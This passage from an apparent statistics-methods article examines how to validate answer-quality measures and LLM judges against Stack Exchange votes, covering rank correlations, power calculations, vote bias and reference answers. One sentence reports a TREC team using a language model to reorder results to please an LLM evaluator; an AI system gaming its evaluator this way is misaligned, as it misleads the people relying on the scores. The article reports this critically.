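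For each question, the researchers calculate Pearson's correlation coefficient between the four normalised values and the four vote counts, then average it over all 7,000 questions. The method assumes that a model that assigns high probability to popular answers will also write answers that people like. That link is indirect because, for example, standard code and phrases repeated from the question are easy to predict whether or not the answer is good.

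To check the assumption, HumanRankEval compared models' scores on its test with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models. The ratings, from 1 November 2023, came from about 90,000 votes. HumanRankEval's correlation with the ratings was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the replies, and 0.85 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. HumanRankEval's correlation was 0.85 when Spearman's coefficient replaced Pearson's. The article's wording suggests that this replacement was made within each question, before the models' average scores were compared with the Arena ratings.

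These results cover models from 2023. The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, so the researchers had to leave out proprietary models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) pursues the same goal with existing tests. Its method learns a weight for each of 21,065 benchmark questions, so that the weighted total ranks models as a chosen set of preferences does. In its experiments, those preferences came from models trained to predict human choices, not from community votes.

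### Was Pearson the right choice?

Gritta and colleagues' first reason for choosing Pearson is that votes and log-likelihoods are continuous, so the distances between values contain information that is lost in ranking. This is reasonable, because luck is less likely to reverse the order of two answers with 80 and 40 votes than two with 20 and 10, and Pearson gives the first pair more weight. But the top answer also benefits most from position and herding, so Pearson on raw votes gives the most weight to the vote count that these biases may have inflated most. Taking logarithms of the votes would reduce that influence while keeping some information about distance, but the article reports no results for this.

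Pearson's coefficient also depends on the distances between the model's values. If a model assigns two answers almost the same probability, swapping them hardly changes Pearson's coefficient, but it changes Spearman's by as much as any other swap of neighbours. Pearson's advantage could come from the distances between the model's values alone. A researcher could test this by correlating the model's raw values with ranked votes, and its ranked values with raw votes.

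The second reason is the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, which rests on very few models. The article does not state how many, but it lists nine general chat models that could plausibly have had an Arena rating. For a correlation r between n pairs of values, the usual interval starts with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.96 / 0.04) = 1.95

The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine models. The 95% interval for z is 1.95 ± 0.80, which converts back to correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. With seven models, the lower end would be 0.75.

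| Measure | Correlation with Arena | 95% interval, assuming nine models |
|---|---|---|
| HumanRankEval, Pearson | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| MT-Bench | 0.92 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| HumanRankEval, Spearman | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.97 |

All the correlations involve the same Arena ratings, so overlapping intervals do not show which measure is better. Williams's test accounts for the shared ratings by including the correlation between the two measures, which is 0.87 for HumanRankEval and MT-Bench and 0.80 for HumanRankEval and the leaderboard. With nine models, the p-values are about 0.43 against MT-Bench and 0.15 against the leaderboard, so chance could explain HumanRankEval's lead over both.

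For the comparison of Pearson with Spearman, the article does not give the correlation between the two sets of scores. The p-value would be about 0.08 if that correlation was 0.90 and about 0.005 if it was 0.95, so the evidence for Pearson could be weak or fairly strong. These calculations also treat the models as independent, but the list includes two sizes of Llama2-Chat and two of Vicuna, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

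The third reason is that Pearson separates models of different sizes more clearly. The researchers tested two families of open models, Pythia in seven sizes and StarCoderBase in four, and counted the topics in which scores rose with every increase in size. For Pythia, this happened in 11 of the 14 topics with Pearson and 5 with Spearman. For StarCoderBase, the counts were 10 and 3.

A topic doesn't count as correctly sorted if even one model is out of place, so these counts exaggerate the difference between Pearson and Spearman. Spearman still did far better than chance, since seven models in random order would be sorted by size only once in 5,040 times. But Pearson did better in both families, and the difference is probably real.

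Some of the clearer separation between models under Pearson could reflect memorisation rather than a better measure of answer quality. Larger models also memorise more of their training data, and Pythia's training data includes Stack Exchange pages. Other websites often copy popular answers, so a model may have seen the top answer many times, and Pearson on raw votes gives that answer the most weight. A researcher could check for this effect by repeating the comparison on questions posted after the models' training ended.

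### Old questions have votes, new ones are unfamiliar

A test is contaminated when a model has seen the test material in training. Gritta and colleagues report that about 2% of the pretraining data for the first Llama came from Stack Exchange, and that Meta used Stack Exchange data to train the models that scored Llama2-Chat's replies. They argue that contamination had little effect on their results, because it would have inflated some models' scores more than others and lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena.

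That argument fails if the models are contaminated to a similar degree, as the researchers partly concede. Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM are all versions of Llama models, so they share much of their training data. Similar contamination might not change the models' order but might make them all appear to agree with voters more than they would on unfamiliar questions. The researchers recommend removing HumanRankEval's questions from future training data, which only the companies that train the models can do.

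Questions posted after a model's training ended avoid the problem, but they have had little time to collect votes. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), from a small data project, gives an average score of 5.2 for a Stack Overflow question, compared with 65 for questions from 2008. Early questions were often basic ones that many programmers had, so age explains only part of the difference.

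There are also far fewer new questions to choose from. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public query tool:

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The monthly number of new Stack Overflow questions has since fallen further, to 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). HumanRankEval had to combine 11 smaller sites to find 500 suitable questions, even with years of archived data. Very few of the new questions Stack Overflow now gets in a month would probably have four answers and 40 votes.

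The counts depend on when someone runs the query. For July, PPC Land reports 1,442, Huxiu 1,304 and Cornelißen 1,175. Deletions could explain a decline, because the tool omits deleted questions, but they don't explain why the June figure rose from 1,076 in PPC Land's article to 1,705 in Cornelißen's. A researcher should save a dated copy of the data, since the same query may return a different set of questions a few months later.

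These figures count questions, and recent figures for votes are harder to find. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* describes 2023 site data in which votes had fallen along with visits and questions. The mix of voters may be changing too. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that AI has pushed expert contributors away from Stack Overflow, while the site now lets complete beginners vote. Forty votes from 2026 may therefore reflect different judgement from forty in 2014.

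The conflict over question age affects only measures that use a trained language model. A program that counts links or runs the code in an answer was never trained on the page, so old questions suit it well. Researchers can test a model-based method with an older model. A model whose training ended in 2022 was not trained on questions from 2023, which have now had about three years to collect votes.

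To test current models, the researcher can lower the minimum number of votes and use more questions. Luck in the voting then partly cancels out across questions, and a power calculation can show how many are needed. Position bias does not cancel out, because it favours the top answer on every page. If there are still too few new questions, the remaining option is to have independent judges rank their answers.

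## What a rank test can detect when neighbouring answers have similar votes

A researcher who tests a quality measure against votes needs enough questions to recognise a good measure even though some vote ranks are wrong. That can take 20 questions or several hundred, depending on how reliable the votes are.

Every rank test has a null hypothesis, roughly that the measure has no tendency to order answers as voters do. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant. A two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, so it can also detect a measure that tends to rank less popular answers higher.

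### Three rank tests

Suppose a measure gives the second-ranked answer a higher value than the third-ranked one on 8 of 10 questions. The sign test uses only that count. Its null hypothesis is that the measure is equally likely to give either answer the higher value. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin flips, 56 have 8 or more heads and 56 have 8 or more tails, so the two-sided p-value is 112 / 1,024, or 0.11.

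The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account how far apart the measure's two values are. It ranks the ten differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a difference of any size is equally likely to favour either answer. The p-value is 0.01 if the two failures have the smallest differences and 0.43 if they have the largest.

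The Wilcoxon test can report differences too often when its symmetry assumption fails. In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) simulated skewed differences that averaged zero, so a test with a 5% threshold should have reported a difference 5% of the time. The Wilcoxon test did so 12% of the time with 50 differences, 63% with 500 and every time with 5,000, while the ordinary t-test stayed between 5% and 6%. Urbano also found that skewed differences are common when researchers compare search engines, and there is no obvious reason why answer-quality measures should be different.

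The same thing can happen with vote ranks. Suppose a measure agrees with voters on the 50 of 100 pairs where its values differ most, and disagrees on the other 50. The sign test gives a p-value of 1, because the measure orders pairs no better than chance. The Wilcoxon test gives about 0.00002, because the measure is right when its values are far apart. A researcher would still be wrong to report that the measure orders answers as voters do.

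*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that still uses the Wilcoxon test by default to compare two sets of numeric scores. The software is for evaluations with 15 to 100 items, where skewness does less damage. But the sign test is safer at any sample size for testing how often a measure orders pairs correctly.

Both tests usually drop tied pairs, in which the measure gives both answers the same value. If a measure ties on 60 of 100 pairs and orders 30 of the other 40 correctly, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002, even though the measure ordered only 30% of all pairs correctly. The number of ties should therefore be reported with the p-value.

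Page's trend test, which Ellis Page published in 1963, checks the whole order at once. Its null hypothesis is that all orders are equally likely on every question. For each question, the researcher multiplies each answer's vote rank by the rank the measure gives it and adds up the products. With four answers, a perfect match gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 30, a complete reversal gives 20, and random orders average 25. If L is the total over n questions, then

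z = (L − 25n) / √(8.33n)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant. (This approximation needs at least a dozen or so questions.)

Four answers have 24 possible orders, so chance gives a perfect order for one question in 24 on average. In a test with 240 questions, a measure that ranks answers at random would order about ten of them perfectly, so ten such examples would not show that a measure works.

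For four answers, z also equals the average Spearman coefficient times √(3n). An average of 0.113 is therefore significant with 100 questions, as is 0.014 with the 7,000 questions of HumanRankEval, where a significant result is almost no evidence that a measure is useful.

A significant trend also does not mean that the measure can order every pair of neighbours. Suppose a measure always places the fourth-ranked answer last and orders the other three at random. Its average Spearman coefficient is 0.6, which is significant with a dozen questions, even though it cannot distinguish between the top three answers. Researchers interested in the top answers should test those ranks directly.

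The six pairs on each question are not independent, because a measure that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The number of correct pairs therefore varies about 20% more than the sign test assumes, so applying the test to all six pairs raises the rate of false positives from 5% to about 10%.

### How much a two-to-one lead tells us

Suppose a question has four answers with 40, 20, 10 and 5 votes, a pattern similar to HumanRankEval, where votes roughly halve from one rank to the next. For each pair of answers, we can calculate how often a lead at least this large would occur if voters chose between the two by flipping a coin. The last two answers have 15 votes in total, and 4,944 of the 32,768 possible sequences give the third-ranked answer 10 or more. Doubling this share to include leads in the other direction gives a probability of 0.30.

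| Vote ranks | Votes | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 40 and 20 | 0.013 |
| Second and third | 20 and 10 | 0.10 |
| Third and fourth | 10 and 5 | 0.30 |
| First and fourth | 40 and 5 | 0.00000008 |

All three pairs of neighbours have the same two-to-one ratio of votes, but only the first pair's difference is significant. The smallest two-to-one lead that reaches significance is 28 votes to 14.

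Real votes carry less information than these calculations assume, because voters do not decide independently. Figl and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which an answer's acceptance led users to vote for it over alternatives that had a similar or higher score beforehand. One person's decision to accept an answer can therefore lead to many votes.

Even a little copying matters. Suppose any two of the 60 votes for the top two answers have a correlation of 0.05. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, so the 60 votes are worth about 15 independent ones, and the p-value rises from 0.013 to about 0.2. More votes would hardly help, because with the same correlation even thousands would be worth fewer than 20 independent ones.

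Position bias changes the null hypothesis. In the 2020 experiment with a popularity label, 59% of workers chose the first of two answers. If readers of two equally good answers behave like that, the one listed first would receive 40 or more of 60 votes about 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% if readers were equally likely to choose either.

However, vote totals can understate the evidence that one answer is better than another, because readers can upvote both. Those shared votes don't show which answer they prefer. If the top two answers have 40 and 20 votes, and 15 people upvoted both, the informative votes split 25 to 5, a much clearer result than 40 to 20. The public archive does not identify voters, so an outside researcher cannot remove this overlap.

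### Why vote medians can mislead

Researchers often summarise a test set by its vote medians, the middle number of votes at each vote rank. If the second and third ranks have medians of 21 and 20, it is tempting to conclude that voters could barely separate them. Here are five invented questions with those medians:

| Question | Votes for second-ranked answer | Votes for third-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
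| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 25 |
| 5 | 150 | 70 |

On four of the five questions, the second-ranked answer has more than twice as many votes as the third, and each of these leads would be significant if voters were independent. The medians don't show this because questions differ so much in popularity.

The medians at two ranks can also differ widely when most pairs of answers are nearly tied. If the pairs had 5 and 4 votes, 9 and 8, 20 and 10, 40 and 39, and 80 and 79, the medians would be 20 and 10, but four of the five pairs would be nearly tied. So we can't infer how many of HumanRankEval's questions have clear gaps from the halving of votes from rank to rank. A researcher should calculate the gap or ratio for each question, then report the median. In the table, the median gap is 12 votes and the median ratio is 2.4.

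### How many pairs a sign test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To calculate how many pairs this takes, let q be the probability that the measure puts a pair in the right order and v the probability that the votes do. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a = qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

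as in the earlier comparison of votes with judges. A sign test has to distinguish a from 50%.

In a sample of n pairs, a useless measure agrees with the votes on 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For a significant result, the observed share has to exceed 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n. For the measure we hope to detect, the observed share averages a, with a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a))/√n. In 80% of samples, it is no more than 0.84 standard deviations below that average. The test therefore has 80% power when

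0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = a − 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

For a measure that orders 80% of pairs correctly, the results are:

| Votes right (v) | Expected agreement (a) | Calculation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | (1.3160 / 0.300)² = 19.2 | 20 |
| 90% | 74% | (1.3485 / 0.240)² = 31.6 | 32 |
| 74% | 64.4% | (1.3822 / 0.144)² = 92.1 | 93 |
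| 62% | 57.2% | (1.3956 / 0.072)² = 375.7 | 376 |

The exact test can need a few more pairs, because the number of agreements has to be a whole number.

The same measure needs 19 times as many pairs in the last row as in the first. Errors in the votes shrink the gap between agreement and the 50% expected from guessing, multiplying it by 2v − 1. When votes are right 62% of the time (v = 0.62), this factor is 0.24, so the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/0.24², or 17. The rest of the increase comes from the larger variance of a rate near 50%.

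The 62% is the rate at which experts preferred the more upvoted answer on Reddit, and the 74% is the rough estimate for accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Neither figure comes from neighbouring ranks, where votes are probably less reliable. The measure is probably less accurate there too, because answers of similar quality are harder to separate. If the measure orders only 65% of neighbouring pairs correctly and votes order 62% correctly, the test needs about 1,500 pairs.

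Planning a study from the Reddit figure is also risky because it is based on just 65 pairs. After correction for experts' mistakes, upvotes were right an estimated 66% of the time, with a range from 51% to 81%. The required sample size would be 211 at 66%, 55 at 81% and more than 54,000 at 51%. A researcher should therefore spend the first part of the budget measuring how often the votes are right.

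### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a researcher tests the 80% measure on the second and third answers to 100 questions, and votes order these pairs correctly 62% of the time. The power is only 30%, so seven in ten such studies would find no significant agreement between the votes and the measure, even though the measure is good. The null result would mainly be due to errors in the votes.

If the measure agrees with votes on 55 of the 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from 45% to 65%. Solving the agreement formula for q, with v at 62%, gives an interval for the measure's accuracy that runs from 30% to more than 100%. The data are therefore compatible with both a measure that is worse than guessing and one that is always right.

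Search research has a similar problem with neighbouring ranks. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined 75 search systems that competed at TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. Human assessors and a language model ranked all the systems similarly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.89. Among the top 20, the coefficient fell to 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. The overall figure was higher because the weak systems were easy to recognise. The human ranking used only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement at the top is probably noise.

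### When a measure agrees too well

If a measure's errors are independent of the voters' errors, even a perfect measure can agree with the votes only as often as the votes are right. A measure that agrees more often must be reproducing some of the voters' mistakes.

Suppose that votes are right on 62% of pairs and a measure agrees with them on 75%. Both can be right on at most 62% of pairs, so they must make the same error on at least 13%. That is about a third of the votes' errors, so the measure is probably predicting the voters' biases.

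*TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a telephone speaker has finished, applies the same idea to its own labels. It estimates that 97.1% of them are correct and warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. Its best model scores 86%, so this limit does not matter yet. The limit for votes is low enough for an ordinary measure to exceed, but it is also uncertain. For the Reddit votes it could be anywhere from 51% to 81%, so only agreement above 81% would be strong evidence of shared bias.

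Agreement below the limit can come from bias too. In an example from the previous section, the earlier and later answers were equally likely to be better, but voters put the earlier one ahead on 67% of pairs. A program that always prefers the earlier answer would agree with these votes on 67% of pairs but be right on only half.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula for correcting such lopsided errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) deals with people checking whether a model's answers are correct, but the formula carries over. Let s be the probability that the earlier answer leads when it is better, and α the probability that it leads when it is worse. If it leads on a share r of all pairs, then the share on which it is actually better is

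θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

In the example, s was 90% and α was 44%, so θ = (0.67 − 0.44) / (0.90 − 0.44) = 50%. The correction recovers the true value, but it requires first estimating s and α from expert labels.

Clarke and Dietz report that one team at TREC deliberately had a language model reorder its search results, expecting another language model to evaluate them. The entry placed 5th in the automatic evaluation and 28th in the human one. A measure trained on votes can also end up matching a flawed reference, even if nobody intends it to.

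### Spearman's correction

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for correlations that unreliable measurement has weakened:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the votes)

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. A program that always gives an answer the same score has a reliability of 1, while a language model whose scores change from run to run has a lower reliability, which the researcher can estimate by running it twice.

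To estimate the reliability of the votes, the researcher could split each answer's votes into two random halves and correlate the two sets of counts. Suppose the correlation is 0.33. The full set is more reliable than either half because it has twice as many votes, and a standard formula puts its reliability at (2 × 0.33) / (1 + 0.33) = 0.50. If the measure is a deterministic program whose correlation with the votes is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √0.50 = 0.42. This estimates how well the program would correlate with votes from an unlimited crowd of the same kind.

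That crowd would still have the same biases. If voters and the program both overrate long answers, part of the observed 0.30 comes from length, and the correction enlarges that part too. The correction can also be too small, because people in one half saw votes from the other. Herding then makes the halves agree more than two separate crowds would, so the votes look more reliable than they are.

The correction does not add power either. It divides the estimate and its margin of error by the same number, so 0.30 ± 0.10 becomes 0.42 ± 0.14 and the p-value stays the same. If the researcher also allows for uncertainty in the reliability, the margin grows. The corrected value helps judge how good a measure might be, but a significant result still requires more data or better labels.

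### Getting more from the same votes

**First against last.** The simplest way to get a clearer reference is to compare the first-ranked answer with the last. If votes order these pairs correctly 80% of the time and the measure does so 90% of the time, their expected agreement is 74% and 32 questions are enough. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) offer support for concentrating on distant pairs. They tested six small language models on two sets of 200 school texts, one that teachers had compared for readability and one of student essays with human grades. The models judged each pair of texts twice, once in each order. A model's consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter.

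Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the reversal on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models recovered the human ranking almost equally well (Spearman coefficients of 0.68 and 0.69). Most of the verdicts that Gemma changed were on close pairs, where mistakes barely affect a text's overall rank.

Those distances came from human ratings of the texts, whereas a large gap in votes can also come from position and early votes, which probably favour the first answer over the last more than they separate any other pair. Comparing the first answer with the last therefore gives more power to detect bias as well as quality. It is also an easier test, because a measure can score the worst of four answers lowest without ranking the best two correctly.

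Requiring a minimum gap in votes keeps the focus on neighbouring ranks but discards data. Suppose a rule keeps 40% of pairs and raises the accuracy of their votes from 62% to 75%. The 80% measure then needs 85 pairs, which takes about 212 questions instead of 376. As a rough guide, a rule reduces the number of questions needed if the share of pairs it keeps, multiplied by the new value of (2v − 1)², is larger than the old value. Here the product is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, compared with 0.058.

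Testing first against second, second against third and third against fourth requires a stricter threshold, because each test can produce a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by three raises the number of questions needed from 376 to 502. Page's trend test uses all six pairs of answers to each question in a single test, so it needs no such adjustment. If agreement is 57.2% for every pair, the average Spearman coefficient is 0.144, and Page's test needs about 126 questions for 80% power.

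The trend test also gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in rank. With four answers, the Spearman coefficient is an average of (2 × agreement − 1) over the six pairs, weighted by the difference in rank, so the first and fourth answers count three times as much as the first and second. If agreement rose from 57.2% for neighbours to 60% for answers two ranks apart and 65% for the first and fourth, the test would need only about 58 questions. The trend test is the best use of the data for a researcher who wants to know whether a measure broadly follows the votes.

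Adding questions reduces the effect of chance but does not remove shared bias. In Spangher and colleagues' data from Mathematics, the longer answer had the higher score 53% of the time. A sign test of a rule that always prefers the longer answer would need about 2,200 pairs to reach 80% power, and with 7,000 questions the result would almost certainly be significant. In a large study, it is therefore useful to compare the measure with simple rules such as "longer first" or "earlier first". On the same data, "earlier first" would agree with votes 67% of the time, so a measure that agrees 60% of the time is of little use, even if its p-value is very small.

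In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found this limit in a different kind of vote. They had five language models rejudge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote. The comparisons covered 33 pairs of AI systems. For the 23 pairs where users preferred one system by at least 60 to 40, Han and Kim checked how many verdicts it took to recover the right winner 95% of the time.

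Twenty-five human votes were enough on 15 of the 23 pairs, and no pair needed more than 100. Two of the language models needed only 25 verdicts on 22 pairs. The other three failed on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. More verdicts could not fix these failures, because the models' preferences differed from the users'.

Two measures can agree because they share a bias. Three of the models, each from a different company, all disagreed with the user's choice of winner on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim point out that the models may share a bias or the users may have voted for the worse reply, and one vote per comparison is not enough to tell which. A Stack Exchange answer can have dozens of votes, which average out individual oddities, but those voters all saw the same page, so their votes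 cannot separate quality from position bias either.

### Adding expert labels

Expert judgments take time, but a test against them can use far fewer pairs. The Reddit experts' agreement with each other implied that each was right about 89% of the time. Against one such expert, the 80% measure needs 34 pairs instead of 376. Those experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so judging 34 pairs would take 9 to 17 hours.

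A researcher with a few expert labels and many votes can also combine them. Arawjo's software does this with language-model scores in place of votes, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the measure agrees with the votes on 57% of 1,000 pairs, and experts then judge 100 of those pairs, chosen at random. If the measure agrees with the votes on 59% of these 100 pairs and with the experts on 78%, the votes understate its accuracy by 19 points. Adding 19 points to the overall 57% gives an estimated accuracy of 76%. In practice, the method gives the votes less weight when they predict the experts' judgements poorly.

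Rank tests need an extra step because an item's rank depends on all the others and cannot be corrected separately. For the Wilcoxon test, Arawjo instead uses the averages of all pairs of differences, which a small labelled sample can correct. In simulations, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5%, while tests on the uncorrected model scores often did not.

High agreement between the model and people did not prevent false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when standard agreement coefficients were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that many researchers call almost perfect. A small systematic bias can produce a significant difference even when most ratings match. In one constructed example, a model scored the written feedback from two versions of a job-interview practice tool. The model favoured long texts, and its scores showed no difference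 between the versions. With 15 human labels per version, the correction showed that the version with shorter texts was better by 1.43 points out of 25.

Arawjo's data are simulated or come from language models scoring text, so they contain no votes from a question-and-answer site. But the formula for the benefit is general. If n items out of N have expert labels, and the cheap labels have a correlation of ρ with the expert ones, the combined data are worth as many expert labels as

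n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

The correlation for votes follows from the earlier assumptions of an 80% measure and independent errors, if we also assume that the experts are always right. With 100 expert labels and votes on 1,000 pairs, the formula gives:

| Votes right | ρ² | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 192 |
| 74% | 0.16 | 117 |
| 62% | 0.04 | 104 |

If votes are right only 62% of the time, 1,000 of them add as much information as four more expert labels. Arawjo considers combining votes with expert labels worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, and useless when it is below 0.2. Under the same assumptions, votes would have to be right about 86% of the time to reach 0.4 and about 77% of the time to reach 0.2. The available estimates for Reddit votes and Stack Overflow acceptance are below both levels. A researcher who can afford 100 expert labels should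 probably analyse those alone.

The combined method also requires human labels for randomly chosen items. Labelling only the pairs on which the measure and the votes disagree would bias the result. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. For a paired test, experts must rate both answers to the same question.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why extra votes eventually stop helping. Feng and colleagues test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using many labels from an automatic judge and a few from people. Their margin of error has one part that shrinks with the number of automatic labels and two that depend only on the human labels, which are needed to estimate how often the judge is wrong. More votes, like more automatic labels, would leave those two parts unchanged. They also find that adding the automatic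 labels gives more power than using the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

A researcher can avoid votes by creating pairs of texts whose correct order is known. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) damaged good texts by adding typing errors, inventing names or replacing an answer with a random one. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon test to check whether language models of the time scored the damaged version lower. The null hypothesis was that both versions received the same distribution of scores. Because the known order is almost always right, a sign test would need only about 20 pairs to detect a measure that orders 80% of pairs correctly, and a null result would point to a weakness in the measure. The test is easy to pass, because a measure that scores a random answer lower may still be unable to tell which of two competent answers is better.

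## Using votes to evaluate machine-written answers

Stack Exchange voters have mostly judged answers by people, but many quality measures now have to evaluate answers by language models, which no crowd has voted on. Researchers use votes for this purpose in three ways, each with its own assumption:

- They test an LLM judge on human answers, then apply it to machine-written ones. This assumes that the judge is about as accurate on both.
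- They treat the top-voted or accepted answer as a reference and compare the machine-written answer with it. This assumes that the reference is correct and current, and that a good answer won't lose marks for taking another approach.
- They train a preference model, which gives each answer a score, to agree with votes. This assumes that whatever voters reward in human answers also separates good machine-written answers from bad ones.

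### Judges that do well on human answers

Human answers to the same question often differ in obvious ways, such as care, relevance and length. An LLM judge can therefore put many pairs of them in the right order without checking whether either answer is correct. If the better answer is also the more polished one in 75% of human pairs, a judge that scores only polish will be right 75% of the time. On pairs of equally polished answers by language models, the same judge would do no better than chance.

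The mistakes look different too. People who are unsure often write something short or hesitant, while a model can explain in confident detail how to use a function that doesn't exist. In 2023, Rosset and colleagues produced fluent errors on purpose. They had ChatGPT write an answer based on web pages, split it into separate claims, make each claim false but believable, and join the claims up again. Paid annotators and GPT-4 then compared the corrupted answers with sound ones:

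| Better answer | Worse answer | Annotators chose the better one | GPT-4 chose the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted human answer | Worst human answer | 79% | 94% |
| ChatGPT's answer based on web pages | Corrupted answer | 75% | 93% |
| ChatGPT's answer without web pages | Corrupted answer | 72% | 90% |
| Top-voted human answer | Corrupted answer | 61% | 87% |

The annotators preferred a deliberately false answer to the top-voted human one 39% of the time. GPT-4 did much better, but the test was fairly easy because the false answers had errors throughout. A real machine-written answer may have one wrong line in an otherwise correct solution.

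A change that helps a judge rank human answers can make it worse on machine-written ones. Adding off-topic answers to the training data of Rosset and colleagues' small vote-trained model roughly doubled its score for ranking human answers, but its agreement with annotators on pairs of machine-written answers fell from 38% to 34%. Guessing would give 50%. A test on human answers can therefore help reject a bad judge, but it can't show that a judge works on machine-written ones.

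### The accepted answer as a reference

Shah, Genc and Araci (2024), who work at Prosus, which owns Stack Overflow, took the second approach in *StackEval*. They built a test of 925 programming questions in 25 languages, posted between January 2018 and September 2023. Each question needed at least one upvote and an accepted answer with at least one upvote. The researchers removed posts with images or links and those longer than 16,000 characters, sampled languages by popularity, and reviewed the questions by hand. They used the accepted answer to each question as the reference.

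One upvote is weak support for a reference, and the asker may not have cast any of the later votes that would reveal a problem. The researchers describe their references as highly voted, but the filter doesn't guarantee that they are.

An LLM judge gives each machine-written answer a mark from 0 to 3. A 2 means the user could proceed without further help, and a 3 means the answer also adds useful detail. The researchers count both as acceptable and report the share of a model's answers that score 2 or 3.

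To check the judge, the researchers took 136 of the questions and had one of four language models answer each. Human experts marked these answers on the same scale, and another expert verified the marks. The researchers then measured how often various LLM judges agreed with the experts about whether an answer was acceptable. They tried each judge with and without the reference, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step before marking.

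| Judge | Question and answer only | With reasoning | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

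The reference helped every judge, but only GPT-4 Turbo gained much (5.3 percentage points). The others gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is one or two answers out of 136. The published margins of error are small because they cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo's 84.4% runs from about 78% to 90% when it also accounts for the choice of questions.

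Part of the gain may come from the judge and the human experts comparing each answer with the same accepted answer, rather than from greater accuracy. An outdated or insecure accepted answer could mislead both in the same way, and their agreement would still count as a success. Experts who tested the code without seeing the accepted answer would provide a better check.

The overall figure also hides which way the judge errs. The best model on StackEval, OpenAI's o1-preview, had 95.5% of its answers accepted. A judge that wrongly rejected 16% of good answers could hardly produce such a rate, so most of its errors are probably wrong acceptances. Suppose that the experts accepted 70% of the 136 answers, and that the judge accepts 95.5% of good answers on both sets. To agree with the experts 84.4% of the time, it would have to accept 41.5% of bad answers. A model that gave good answers 60% of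 the time would then get a rate of

0.60 × 95.5% + 0.40 × 41.5% = 74%

This judge would make weak models look much better than they are, even though it would probably still rank them below strong ones.

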